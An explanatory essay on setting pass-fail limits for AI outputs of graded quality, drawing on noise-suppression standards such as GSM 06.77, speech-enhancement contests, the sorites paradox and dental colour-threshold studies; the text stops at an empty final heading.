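# Setting and applying pass-fail criteria for AI outputs whose quality is a matter of degree

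## What makes an AI output good enough

A pass-fail criterion is a rule for deciding whether to accept or reject a piece of work. Such rules are easy to write when the work is either right or wrong, as when a sum adds up or a program runs. But much of what AI systems produce is only better or worse, and how good it has to be depends on its intended use. Manufacturers, psychologists who study perception and school examiners have long made yes-or-no decisions about matters of degree, and people who test AI systems borrow from all of them.

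It is hard to decide when everyday AI outputs are good enough if their quality is a matter of degree, as with a phone call after software has removed the traffic noise, a one-paragraph summary of a report, or a reply to a customer's complaint.

The cleaned call can't be compared with a true version, because no recording exists of that voice at that moment without the traffic. Researchers get round this in the laboratory by adding noise to a clean recording. Even then, many slightly different sounds would serve a listener equally well, and a call that is good enough for the person at the other end may not be good enough for software that takes notes. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, added noise at nine settings, and ran a widely used denoiser over both the noisy versions and the originals. Four speech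 recognition systems then transcribed the audio with and without denoising. In all 40 combinations of recognizer and condition, the denoised speech produced more errors, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. In loud background noise, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words a transcript gets wrong) of OpenAI's Whisper rose from about 9% to about 26%. The study covers one denoiser and includes no listening test, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the cleaned audio. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) did include listening tests, in which enhancement consistently improved sound quality, but it helped speech recognition only in a narrow set of cases.

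Somebody can write a model summary to compare others with, but any model summary suits only one purpose. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the general-purpose summary an ignis fatuus (an illusory goal) and argued that what a summary should contain depends on the situation, the audience and the use. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher wants the methods and statistics, a family doctor wants contraindications and advice for patients, and a summary that satisfies one may be useless to the other. The researchers asked 20 volunteers to judge summaries written to answer the volunteers' own questions. They did not treat agreement between judges as a sign of good data, because readers with different backgrounds should disagree.

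A reference answer can mislead even when the reader and the purpose stay fixed. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) broke physicians' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the clinical notes that a language model would receive. They found support for 18.8% of the facts. The rest may well be true, since a physician also draws on conversations and decisions made at discharge. But a model that recovered every supported fact would still match fewer than one in five of the physicians' facts, and a tester who judged it only by that match would fail it.

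Good replies to complaints vary even more. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) lists ingredients for a hotel's answer to a bad review, including redress, an explanation of policy, an apology, appreciation and encouragement to write again. A manager can combine these in many defensible ways. An apology with a clear account of the policy may satisfy a guest who felt ignored and anger one who wanted a refund. Tone matters separately from content. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), many emails by human players carried the right message in the wrong tone, and a more professional rewrite probably helped reverse some refusals. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) observes that one reference answer, or a few, can hardly cover the range of possible outputs in such open-ended tasks. *When Does an Interpretation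 Count as Established?* (2026) concludes that a research report qualifies only relative to a query, a context, a set of dimensions and a procedure for judging.

### Quality, measure, limit and verdict

In everyday talk, "quality" can mean several different things. Suppose the cleaned call is going to transcription software. The quality that matters is how well the software can recover the words. A quality measure is a number or ordered level for how good an output is in one respect, here the word error rate. The limit is the worst value of the measure that the buyer will accept, say 10%, and the verdict is pass or fail.

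A measure may improve while the quality that matters does not. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), three enhancement systems all raised four automatic quality scores, but their effects on speech recognition varied by system and by recognizer. The measure may also be the wrong one from the start. A data scientist interviewed in Vogelsang and Borg's *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) gave the example of software that looks for errors in a dataset. If 10% of the entries are wrong, a detector that never reports an error is 90% accurate but finds nothing. Another of the four interviewees complained that customers do not understand performance measures. A customer who signs a contract for "90% accuracy" may therefore have agreed to a limit without knowing what would pass.

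A pass-fail verdict can also apply either to one output (an item verdict) or to the AI system, based on many outputs (a system verdict). "This summary is acceptable" is an item verdict. "95% of summaries are acceptable" is evidence for a system verdict, but any given summary may still be unacceptable. A requirement that a certain share of summaries be acceptable needs two limits, one for judging each summary and another for the share that must pass. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, make the same distinction for a model grader, a language model that rates another system's outputs. The grader may allow or suppress each output, or it may estimate how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. For both uses, someone has to choose what share of raters must call an output toxic before it counts as toxic, and Guerdan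 and colleagues treat that choice as a policy decision.

A grader can accurately estimate what share of outputs is acceptable and still misjudge many individual outputs. A false accept is a pass given to an unacceptable output or system, and a false reject is a fail given to an acceptable one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are unacceptable, and a model grader makes 30 false accepts and 30 false rejects. It rejects 50 summaries, so its estimate that 95% are acceptable is correct. But 60 of its verdicts are wrong, and 30 of the 50 unacceptable summaries reach readers.

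If the measure stays the same, a stricter limit reduces false accepts but adds false rejects. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. For example, when call audio is cleaned up badly, friends chatting have to repeat a sentence, but the word lost in a medical consultation may be a dose. Only a better measure or more measurement reduces both errors at once.

### Two kinds of doubt near the line

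Suppose a company requires its replies to complaints to be warm. One reply thanks the customer for writing, regrets the inconvenience in half a sentence and goes straight to the refund. Managers who have read the whole reply and know the customer's history may still disagree about whether it is warm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this an absolute borderline case, one that no possible inquiry could settle because the question itself is incomplete.

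Now suppose that a contract for call cleaning requires a word error rate of 10% or less over all the calls of a given month. Over those calls the rate is a definite number, on one side of the limit or the other. The tester checks transcripts for a sample of 200 calls and gets 9.6%. There is doubt here too, but it comes entirely from the sample, and checking every call would remove it. This is a relative borderline case, one that only the present means of inquiry leave open. The encyclopedia's own example is a boy whom nobody can classify as obese by eye, until his mother calculates his body mass index. (The index leaves some borderline cases of its own.)

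Measurement error and vagueness need different remedies. To deal with measurement error, the tester can check more calls, use a more exact method, or leave a guard band, a margin that allows for the error. These steps don't help with a vague word like "warm". Someone with authority has to decide what the word will cover, preferably with examples from both sides of the line. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that vagueness concerns which features count and how much each weighs, as well as where the threshold lies, so the decision has to cover both. The company's definition will also depart a little from ordinary usage. Nobody can prove such a definition true, so the test is whether it is simple, useful, and classifies most clear cases as ordinary usage does.

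The two doubts often occur together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when model graders scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score. Averaging the ten gives a steadier estimate of that grader's typical score but doesn't clarify what "warm" means. Human ratings need the same care. Guerdan and colleagues separate lapses of attention from real differences in how people read the task, and both of these from the distortion caused by making raters choose between "yes" and "no" when they find both equally reasonable. Letting raters answer "maybe" or tick both answers records that they found both reasonable. Without that information, they found, the usual way of choosing a model grader can select one that performs up to 34% worse than the grader a better method would have picked.

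### The argument from small steps

Any line through a graded quality invites an old objection, usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus, who in the fourth century BC asked how many grains of wheat make a heap. For the phone call it runs as follows:

1. A call with no audible traffic is acceptable.
2. If a call is acceptable, a call with a tenth of a decibel more traffic noise is acceptable too.
3. Therefore a call in which traffic drowns the voice is acceptable.

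Four hundred uses of the second premise add 40 decibels. The same argument run in reverse, from the drowned call down to the silent street, leads to the conclusion that no call is acceptable. Since both conclusions are absurd, most philosophers look for the fault in the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, rejecting that premise in ordinary logic means that somewhere along the series an acceptable call must sit right next to an unacceptable one. Epistemicists accept this and hold that the boundary is real but nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that there is a cut-off, though no particular point is the cut-off. A tester can stay out of this dispute, because a boundary that nobody can locate is of no use in a contract.

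The mathematician Émile Borel had a more practical idea in 1907. He proposed replacing the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, because people apply a vague word differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "tall". If people's thresholds for the word center on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, half of them will call a man of 180 cm tall, and about 84% will call a man of 185 cm tall. Each extra millimeter slightly raises the share of people who would call a man tall, though it never turns a short man into a tall one, and these small increases add up. Similarly, a tenth of a decibel can shift the share of listeners who object to a call.

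The curve still does not set a limit. Any reason for a limit of 10% would support 10.1% almost as well, so one output will pass while a nearly identical one fails. The same problem arises in law. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, recounts a case from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which a series of otherwise identical defendants have a right to prosecution "within a reasonable time". A single day makes no difference to what is reasonable, yet at some point in the series the court must try one defendant and dismiss the charges against the next.

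A court must either try a person or not, and much the same holds for AI outputs: a team must decide whether to ship a release, pay a supplier or block a message. If the team sets no pass-fail line, these decisions will depend on how the person on duty feels that day, which nobody else can check or contest. Drawing a line is also less arbitrary than it looks. Choosing 10% over 10.1% is arbitrary, but a team can have good reasons to choose 10% over 40%. Endicott's more serious warning is that a precise rule can be arbitrary in a worse way, when it no longer serves the reasons for having it. For example, a limit on word errors that counts a missing "um" the same as a missing dose would be precise but wrong for a clinic.

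Small declines in quality are a real danger when they accumulate. A team that compares each release only with the previous one may accept twenty changes in a row, each too slight to matter, and end up with a product it would have rejected at the start. A fixed limit prevents this, even if its exact position is a convention.

A declared middle zone makes the line between pass and fail less harsh. The tester sets two limits, accepts outputs beyond the better one, rejects those beyond the worse one, and refers those in between to a person. Philosophers object that three-part schemes need two sharp lines instead of one, and that the argument from small steps applies to both. The objection is logically sound, but in practice the stakes at each line are lower, because a tiny difference now separates an automatic decision from a person's judgment instead of separating release from rejection. The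 person must still say yes or no, and their time costs money. Referral also takes time that some uses do not have. A reply to a complaint can wait an hour for a supervisor, but nobody can hold back live speech for review. For calls, a middle zone makes sense mainly when judging the whole system, where a result in that zone means more testing before release.

### Tolerances, thresholds and rubrics

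Three established practices can be used to set and justify a pass-fail threshold. One is the engineering tolerance, which is the permitted range of a quantity. For example, a resistor sold as 100 ohms, plus or minus 1%, is acceptable anywhere from 99 to 101 ohms. A tolerance also suits an AI output when a number tracks its quality closely, as word error rate does for a call transcript.

Perceptual testing uses people's reactions to set two thresholds. The perceptibility threshold is the size of flaw that half of observers notice, and the acceptability threshold is the size that half find unacceptable. This method suits a phone call when a person is listening, because callers tolerate a good deal of noise that they can plainly hear.

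A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model grader uses to score an output. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), for example, a model grader scores free-text answers about patients' records from 0 to 2. The question determines which details an answer needs, and the reference answer is only for guidance.

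## Writing a requirement for a graded quality, with noise suppression as the example

Whichever practice a team borrows from, it first has to write a requirement. For most software, the requirement can describe the correct output, but this doesn't work for a task such as finding stop signs in photographs. Nobody can turn "Return only images that contain stop signs" into rules that pick out exactly those images. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Daniel Berry proposes that a requirement for such a task should consist of the measures people use to evaluate the system, the acceptable values of those measures, and the facts about the context that justify those values.

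Berry's example is a program that searches 1,000 images, of which 200 show a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them show one. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign images it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of the returned images that are correct, is only 47.5%. If engineers want the images to train another system, the low precision does little harm, because people can remove the 210 false finds, and checking 400 images is quicker than searching 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same precision is dangerous, because nobody has time to check and each false find may make the car brake for no reason in front of another driver. The scores are the same in both uses, so criteria that list only scores and limits, without the use, would either pass both or fail both.

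For recall, however, Berry wants the program to find at least as many signs as people do in both uses, and guesses that people find about 99%. If that guess is right, 95% recall is too low even for collecting images, because checking the signs the program found does not recover the ones it missed.

Berry's three parts fit on a form with six entries, headed by a sentence that describes the intended use. In the following form for the car, the measures and limits are Berry's, and the other entries are illustrations.

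| Entry | Stop-sign finder in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Quality | Finds stop signs and ignores everything else |
| Measure | Recall and precision |
| Test conditions | Images from the car's own camera by day, at night and in rain |
| Limit | At least as good as people on both measures (about 99%) |
| Share of cases that must meet it | Every light and weather condition |
| Who judges | People who label the images without seeing the program's answers |

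Berry concedes that the final decision still takes judgment. For instance, one measure might narrowly miss its limit while all the others beat theirs. A team should decide how to handle that case before the test, because once the results are in, everyone knows which decision suits them. The entry for the share of cases is a good place to write the decision down.

### Less noise, worse speech

Noise suppression shows why a form may need several lines. Many times a second, a typical suppressor estimates how much of the sound in each frequency band is noise and turns that part down. Soft consonants such as "f" and "s" resemble hiss, so a suppressor that removes more noise also tends to remove more speech, which leaves the voice muffled or metallic.

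A single quality rating cannot show which of these faults a listener heard. The UN's International Telecommunication Union addressed this in *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems that include noise suppression* (2003), a standard usually called P.835. It gives listeners separate scales for the speech alone, the background alone and the overall quality.

*CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for neural networks that help people with hearing loss follow a conversation. The organizers recorded groups of four people talking at a table while 18 loudspeakers played cafeteria noise. One person in each group wore smart glasses with microphones and another wore hearing-aid shells. Seven teams tried to extract the voices of a wearer's companions, and listeners rated the results from 1 to 5 on the three P.835 scales. In a separate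 test, listeners wrote down what one of the companions said.

Two of the hearing-aid systems had almost the same overall rating:

| Hearing-aid system | Overall | Speech | Background | Words written down correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEC, Approach1 | 2.79 | 4.30 | 1.96 | 45% |
| AHU-IEI, v1-011 | 2.75 | 2.77 | 3.58 | 59% |

MTEC's system kept the voices natural but left the noise intrusive, while AHU-IEI's did roughly the opposite. Listeners understood far more with AHU-IEI's system, but the two had similar overall ratings, so a buyer who saw only those ratings would think the systems interchangeable.

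A limit on background noise alone would be even worse. On the glasses recordings, team ASNTU's system scored 4.11 for background, higher than the 3.82 listeners gave to microphones worn close to the speakers' mouths. But its speech score of 1.61 was the lowest of all.

### GSM 06.77, clause by clause

Telephone engineers wrote a full requirement for noise suppressors long before neural networks became the usual method. GSM 06.77 sets recommended minimum performance for suppressors in mobile phones. Its text and test plan appear in *CRs to TS 06.77 on Addition of test plan and tidying (R99)* (2001), from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. The suppressor cleans the sound before the codec compresses the speech for transmission. Nearly every clause uses the same phone with the suppressor off as the baseline.

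The suppressor must not noticeably harm clean speech. To test this, 24 listeners hear the same sentence with and without suppression and must choose the version they prefer, even if unsure. With four talkers and repeats in both orders, this gives 384 votes for each of the codec's eight bit rates. If the suppressor makes no difference, the suppressed version should get about half the votes. The suppressor fails if that share falls below 45%, because chance would not easily explain such a shortfall.

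The suppressor also must not add anything unpleasant to noisy speech. To test this, listeners rate single samples on a five-point scale from "no unpleasant effects" to "severely unpleasant effects", and the suppressor fails if it scores significantly worse than the plain codec in even one condition.

Those clauses only rule out harm, so a separate comparison tests for benefit. Listeners compare the phone with and without suppression on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". They do this in car noise, street noise, and babble (the noise of restaurants and open offices), each at two levels. The suppressor passes this test if listeners prefer it in at least four of the six conditions and find it at least equal in the rest.

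"Prefer" and "equal" have statistical definitions. The tester divides the mean score by its standard error, *S*/√*N*, where *S* is the standard deviation of the votes and *N* is the number of votes. The suppressor is "preferred" if the result is clearly above zero (more than about 1.65) and "equal" if it is not clearly below zero (no less than about −1.65). With the planned 192 votes and a standard deviation of 1, a mean just above 0.12 is enough to count as a preference, which is a very small benefit on a scale where "slightly better" is worth 1 point.

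The next clause therefore sets a minimum size for the benefit, in decibels of signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how far the speech stands out above the noise. The test plan derives this figure from listeners' scores, because a meter reading would not show what listeners gained. Listeners also judge an "ideal" suppressor, which is a recording into which the engineers mixed 3, 6 or 9 dB less noise. The tester plots those scores against the decibels and reads off the improvement that matches the real suppressor's score. That improvement must be at least 6 dB in two of the conditions and at least 4 dB in two of the other four, with an allowance for statistical error.

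The delay limits can be checked without listeners. The suppressor may wait for at most 5 ms of extra sound before it produces its output, and the total added delay, including computing time, may not exceed 10 ms. A formula converts the number of operations into computing time, so an algorithm that needs 4 million weighted operations per second counts as taking 1.6 ms.

One clause gives a suppressor two seconds to adapt to the noise, and testers delete the first two seconds of every sample before anyone listens to it. A phone that garbles the first words of a call could therefore pass these listening tests.

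A quick way to check any such requirement is to imagine trivial systems that might pass it. A suppressor that does nothing harms no speech, adds no odd sounds and causes no delay, so it would fail only the clauses on preference and decibels. One that mutes everything would fail on clean speech. The same check would have caught the dataset tool from Vogelsang and Borg's interviews, which was 90% accurate without ever reporting an error.

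### Why four conditions out of six

In an earlier trial, no candidate met all the requirements, which made no allowance for a weak condition. In 1999 Ericsson, Matra Nortel, Mitsubishi Electric, Motorola, Nokia and Siemens each submitted a suppressor, and five laboratories tested them in six languages. Under the rules at the time, listeners had to prefer the suppressor in every noisy condition for it to pass. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, reported that each suppressor failed between 5 and 13 requirements. When the committee recounted the same votes on the same recordings with "at least equal" in place of "preferred", the range fell to between 0 and 7.

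All six also failed repeatedly when the background was music or other people talking. According to the report, it is doubtful whether a suppressor should try to remove such sounds at all. Someone on a phone call may want the listener to hear the concert. The description of the use leaves this open, and testing cannot settle it.

The trial also showed that a suppressor can have few failures without providing a large benefit. Ericsson's suppressor had the fewest failures and did best on the test for unnatural effects, but it came last on the committee's preferred measure, a total of listeners' preferences, with 12.0 points. Motorola's came first with 21.1, despite nine failures. The committee could not agree on a winner and published minimum requirements instead.

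A rule that a system must succeed in at least *k* of *n* conditions makes sense when each test is uncertain. Suppose a noise suppressor helps in all six conditions and has an 80% chance of passing the test in each. If the tests are independent, it will pass all six only 26% of the time, so a rule requiring all six would usually reject a good product. It will pass at least four 90% of the time. A useless suppressor with a 5% chance of passing each test by luck would pass at least four in about one of every 12,000 six-test evaluations.

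The drawback is that the maker can choose where to fall short. Babble accounts for two of the six conditions, so a phone could pass GSM 06.77 without any benefit in restaurants. The "at least equal" requirement limits how poorly the phone can do in the remaining conditions, and a buyer who cares about restaurants can make the babble conditions compulsory.

### Required and desired levels

Another 3GPP specification, TS 26.131, covers the sound of phones more generally. For handsets with wideband sound (a wider range of frequencies than old telephone lines carried), ETSI's *Terminal acoustic characteristics for telephony* (2024) gives these limits for speech sent from a noisy place:

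| Score from 1 to 5 | Required | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Background noise | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Overall | none | none |

This is the official text of version 18.1.0, and 3GPP's page for *Terminal acoustic characteristics for telephony* listed no newer version in November 2025. The scores are software estimates of the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, and these estimates can be wrong.

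A phone "shall" reach 3.0 for speech, the required level, and "should" reach 3.5, the desired level. A phone that scores between the two, such as 3.2, passes without review, unlike an output in the middle zone where a person reviews doubtful cases. Makers can see from the desired level where the standard may go next, and buyers can ask for phones that meet it. However, the desired level has no force unless somebody attaches a consequence to it, such as a higher price or a label on the box.

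For a phone held away from the head in hands-free use, ETSI gives only desired levels, 3.4 for speech and 2.3 for noise. For handsets with a still wider range of frequencies, 3GPP's *Sending performance in the presence of ambient noise* sets higher figures of 3.7 for speech, with 3.9 desired, and 2.7 for noise. Those scores come from a different scale, so you can't tell from the numbers alone how much stricter the requirement is.

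Because the requirement sets separate minimum scores for speech and noise, a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. If it set a minimum only for the overall score, a maker could offset damaged speech with a very quiet background. But without a minimum for overall quality, a phone that scores just above the other two minimums could still sound poor to most people.

### Small tests and hidden failures

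GSM 06.77 treats a noise suppressor as harmless if it is "not significantly worse." Whether a suppressor passes depends partly on the size of the test, because a small test produces weak evidence and will rarely show that anything is significantly worse.

Suppose a suppressor harms clean speech, and only 42% of votes favor it in the long run. The table shows how often it would pass the forced-choice test with different numbers of votes. It also shows an alternative rule that requires the maker to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 45%. The calculation treats all votes as independent, although in practice each listener casts many of them.

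| Votes | Share needed, "not significantly worse" | Harmful suppressor passes | Share needed, alternative rule | Harmful suppressor passes | Harmless suppressor passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 45% | 12% | 49% | under 1% | 64% |
| 96 | 40% | 65% | 53% | 1% | 24% |
| 24 | 30% | 86% | 62% | 3% | 15% |

Under the original wording, cutting the test from 384 votes to 96 raises the harmful suppressor's chance of passing from about one in eight to about two in three. 3GPP guards against this by treating 384 votes as the minimum. But it makes the suppressor's maker, who benefits from a smaller test, responsible for the testing, and only recommends using an outside laboratory.

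The alternative rule uses a margin of non-inferiority, which is the largest loss the buyer will tolerate, stated in advance. Here the margin is five percentage points below an even split. The maker has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin, so a small test is now harder to pass. The last column shows that even with 384 votes, a perfectly harmless suppressor fails more than a third of the time. Its maker would need more votes or a wider margin. A wider margin is legitimate if the buyer can accept the larger loss, but not if it is chosen just to reduce the number of votes needed.

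TS 26.131 sets a margin of this kind in its clause on delay. When the network delays and loses packets of speech, the phone's estimated quality may drop by at most 0.3 points from its score on a perfect connection. The total delay in both directions must stay within 190 ms, or 230 ms in the harsher of the two network tests. ETSI warns that this comparison does not measure absolute quality. A phone that starts at 2.0 may drop to 1.7 and pass. A requirement with a relative margin therefore needs a fixed minimum, which also stops small losses from building up over successive releases.

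Another weakness of TS 26.131 is that its limits for noisy places apply to an average across noise conditions. The wideband handset test covers eight conditions, according to 3GPP's *Send speech quality and noise intrusiveness in the presence of ambient noise*. Suppose a phone scores 3.3 for speech in seven of them and 1.0, the lowest possible score, in the eighth. Its average is (7 × 3.3 + 1.0) / 8 = 3.01, and it passes. If it scores 3.9 in the other seven, its average is 3.54, which reaches even the desired level, although speech would still be very poor on calls from the eighth kind of place, such as a railway station.

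The obvious remedy is to set a minimum for each condition as well as a limit for the average. GSM 06.77 effectively sets such a minimum, because a suppressor fails if it makes speech significantly worse in any of the six conditions. Each added limit is another chance to fail by bad luck, so the minimum for a single condition should be somewhat lower than the limit for the average.

### A form for a neural suppressor

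Suppose a company sells smart glasses that use a neural network to suppress noise, so that people with hearing loss can follow their friends' conversation in a café. The glasses can also display captions. The six noise conditions in the requirement are other people's voices, kitchen clatter and music, each at a moderate and a high level. Music is included because the wearer wants it removed, whereas someone phoning from a concert may want the other person to hear it.

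| Quality | Measure | Test conditions | Limit | Share of cases | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | P.835 speech rating | Six café noises | Required 3.2, desired 3.7 | Required level in all six, desired level in four | People with hearing loss |
| Unobtrusive background | P.835 background rating | Six café noises | Required 2.4, desired 2.8 | Same | People with hearing loss |
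| Words understood | Share of a companion's words that listeners write down | Six café noises | Required 57% and no fewer than with the suppressor off, desired 63% | Same | People with hearing loss |
| No harm in quiet | Share of votes for "on" over "off" | Quiet room | True share at least 45%, with 95% confidence | Men's and women's voices separately | People with hearing loss |
| Short delay | Time from microphone to ear | The glasses as sold | 20 ms, including computing | Every measurement | Instrument |
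| Usable captions | Word error rate | Six café noises | At most 1 point above unprocessed sound | Every recognizer the glasses use | Software, with transcripts that people have checked |

The first three limits come from the glasses recordings in the CHiME-9 contest. Two of the ranked systems would meet the required levels on average:

| System for the glasses | Speech | Background | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
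| MTEC, Approach2 | 3.69 | 2.71 | 57% |
| SFU-SpeechEnhancer | 3.27 | 2.42 | 60% |
| Waseda-NTT (unranked) | 3.74 | 2.85 | 64% |
| Microphones close to the mouth | 4.57 | 3.82 | 87% |

The desired levels are close to what Waseda-NTT's system achieved. The organizers had listeners rate that system but left it out of the ranking because the team had trained it on data outside the approved list. Recordings from the microphones near the speakers' mouths show how much room for improvement remains.

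Choosing between the two ranked systems took some interpretation. MTEC was slightly ahead on the contest's combined score and SFU did better on words, but the evidence for a real difference was weak in both cases. MTEC was clearly better on overall quality, and Sutherland and colleagues named it the winner on that basis. A contest can settle a close result this way, but a supplier who lost a contract on such a rule would have some grounds to complain unless the requirement had stated it from the start.

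The contest provides limited evidence for this form. Its scores are averages over the whole test set, so they do not show whether any system would reach the required level in all six noises. The published results also include no unprocessed recording, so they do not show whether listeners would have understood more with the suppressor off. The 32 listeners in each test all reported normal hearing, but the technology is for people with hearing loss, so the last column of the form specifies different judges. Human judges are necessary because the contest's six automatic measures ranked the systems very differently from the way listeners did.

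The delay limit is stricter than the contest's. The contest let teams use up to 20 ms of future sound and did not count computing time, because such devices vary too much in computing power. A wearer hears the whole delay, so the form includes computing time and requires the delay to be measured on the finished product. The contest's results don't show that any system can meet this limit.

The requirement has a separate line for captions because denoising can make speech harder for software to recognize, as Chondhekar and colleagues found. Every combination of recognizer and condition they tested would fail a 1-point margin. The simplest way for the company to pass is to send the unprocessed sound to the captioning software.

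If the company used the same form for hearing aids, it would reject every system that the contest's listeners rated. AHU-IEI's winning system would fail with a speech score of 2.77, even though its listeners wrote down 59% of the words, compared with 45% for the next best system. Rejecting it would probably be a mistake for users who mainly want to understand what friends are saying. The company would then have good reason to lower the limit for natural speech, provided that people with hearing loss accept the distortion if it lets them understand more words.

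## Finding where people notice a flaw and where they object to it

Before the company lowers its limit for natural speech, it needs to know how much distortion people with hearing loss will tolerate. The contest results don't show this, because nobody asked the listeners what they would accept.

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, has a standard method for finding where people notice a flaw and where they object to it. Researchers make versions of the same thing with increasingly large flaws, ask people about each version, and plot the share who notice the flaw against its size. The result is usually an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function. It resembles the curve Borel proposed for vague words, except that researchers measure this one. A second curve, for the share of people who find the flaw unacceptable, gives the acceptability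 threshold.

### The curve and its formula

Researchers often fit a logistic function to the answers. In the form that appears in *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, the chance that someone reports a flaw of size x is

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here α is the size at which the curve is halfway up, and β sets how steeply it rises. The guess rate γ is how often people report a flaw when there is none, and the lapse rate λ is how often they miss even a very large flaw. If γ and λ are both zero, half of the observers notice a flaw of size α, so α is the perceptibility threshold.

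Guessing inflates the raw figures. Suppose 10% of listeners report a flaw in an untouched recording and 55% report one in a slightly damaged version. To correct for guessing, the tester subtracts the guess rate γ, here 10%, and divides by 1 − γ, which gives (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 50%. When people must choose among n options, γ is 1/n, so with two options, 75% correct answers correspond to a true detection rate of 50%.

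The 50% point is only a convention. If the limit is where half of people object, half will object to an output that only just passes. A company whose customers can easily leave may prefer to set the limit where 10% object. On a logistic curve without guesses or lapses, that point is 2.2/β below α (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, because the odds at 10% are one to nine).

A strict limit therefore depends on the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint, and the slope is easy to get wrong. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who has answered correctly on all 49 trials with the strongest stimulus. On the fiftieth, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the formula assumes no lapses, this one mistake cuts the fitted slope almost in half, from 1.05 to 0.56. If the formula allows a small lapse rate, the slope barely changes. On a logistic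 curve, halving the slope doubles the distance between the 50% point and the 10% point.

### Noticing and objecting to the color of a tooth

Dentists have studied both thresholds because a crown has to match the teeth around it. They measure a mismatch with CIEDE2000, a formula that combines differences in lightness, hue and strength of color into one number. Identical colors score 0. The technical report ISO/TR 28642 recommends a perceptibility threshold of 0.8 and an acceptability threshold of 1.8, according to *Validation of a Hyperspectral Imaging System for Color Measurement* (Tejada-Casado, Ghinea and colleagues, 2022). By these values, most people would see a mismatch of 1.3 and most would accept it.

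An experiment by Paravina, Ghinea and colleagues (2015) produced the same two values. At seven research sites, 175 people compared 60 pairs of ceramic samples in a viewing booth. The participants were dentists, dental students, auxiliaries, technicians and laypeople, in equal numbers. The recommended values are averages, and the thresholds behind them differed significantly between sites and between some of the groups.

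In *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, Schussler, Kawakami and colleagues (2024) also used a viewing booth. They showed 20 dentists and 20 patients 22 pairs of shade tabs, the samples dentists use to choose a crown's color. The observers said whether they saw a difference and, if so, whether it would be acceptable in a patient's mouth. All of them were between 18 and 35 and had passed a color-matching test, which many real patients might fail.

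Half of the dentists noticed a difference at 2.29 and half objected at 2.41, so a dentist who could see a mismatch usually rejected it. Half of the patients noticed at about the same point, 2.27, but half objected only at 2.83. The difference between 2.41 and 2.83 was not statistically significant, though with 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference.

These thresholds are not precise to two decimal places. All four lie between 2.2 and 2.9, and only two of the 22 pairs had a color difference in that range. Of the dentists, 60% rejected the pair that differed by 2.36, but only 10% rejected the pair that differed by 2.60, even though its colors were further apart. The dentists evidently cared about something that a single number for color difference leaves out.

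A 10% limit would be even less reliable. For the dentists, each extra unit of color difference multiplied the odds of noticing by 3.36, so β is ln 3.36, or about 1.21. This puts the 10% point 1.8 units below the threshold, at roughly 0.5. But every pair that differed by less than 1.8 units consisted of two tabs of the same nominal shade, so the study can't separate real detection of tiny differences from false alarms in that range.

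Wesselbaum, Dirksen and colleagues tested conditions closer to how people normally see teeth in *Perception and Acceptance of Shade Variances in the Smile* (2024). They photographed rows of denture teeth, changing the color of one front tooth, and showed each picture for four seconds to 80 people with no training in judging color. The viewers rated on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 whether the two front teeth had the same color, then saw the picture again and rated whether the shades were harmonious.

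The resulting thresholds were 3.69 and 4.16, but they do not mean quite the same thing as the others. Wesselbaum and colleagues' thresholds on an older color scale are the points where the trend line for the average rating crosses 50, and they presumably found the CIEDE2000 values the same way. An average of 50 could mean that half of the viewers saw a clear difference, or that all of them were unsure. The rating scale also had an odd starting point, since even identical front teeth scored only 71 out of 100 for having the same color.

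| Study | Observers | What they looked at | Half notice | Half object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravina and colleagues | 175 dental workers, students and laypeople | Ceramic samples in a booth | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Schussler and colleagues | 20 dentists | Shade tabs in a booth | 2.29 | 2.41 |
| Schussler and colleagues | 20 patients | Shade tabs in a booth | 2.27 | 2.83 |
| Wesselbaum and colleagues | 80 laypeople | Photographs of a row of teeth | 3.69 (midpoint of scale) | 4.16 (midpoint of scale) |

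### Carrying a threshold into another setting

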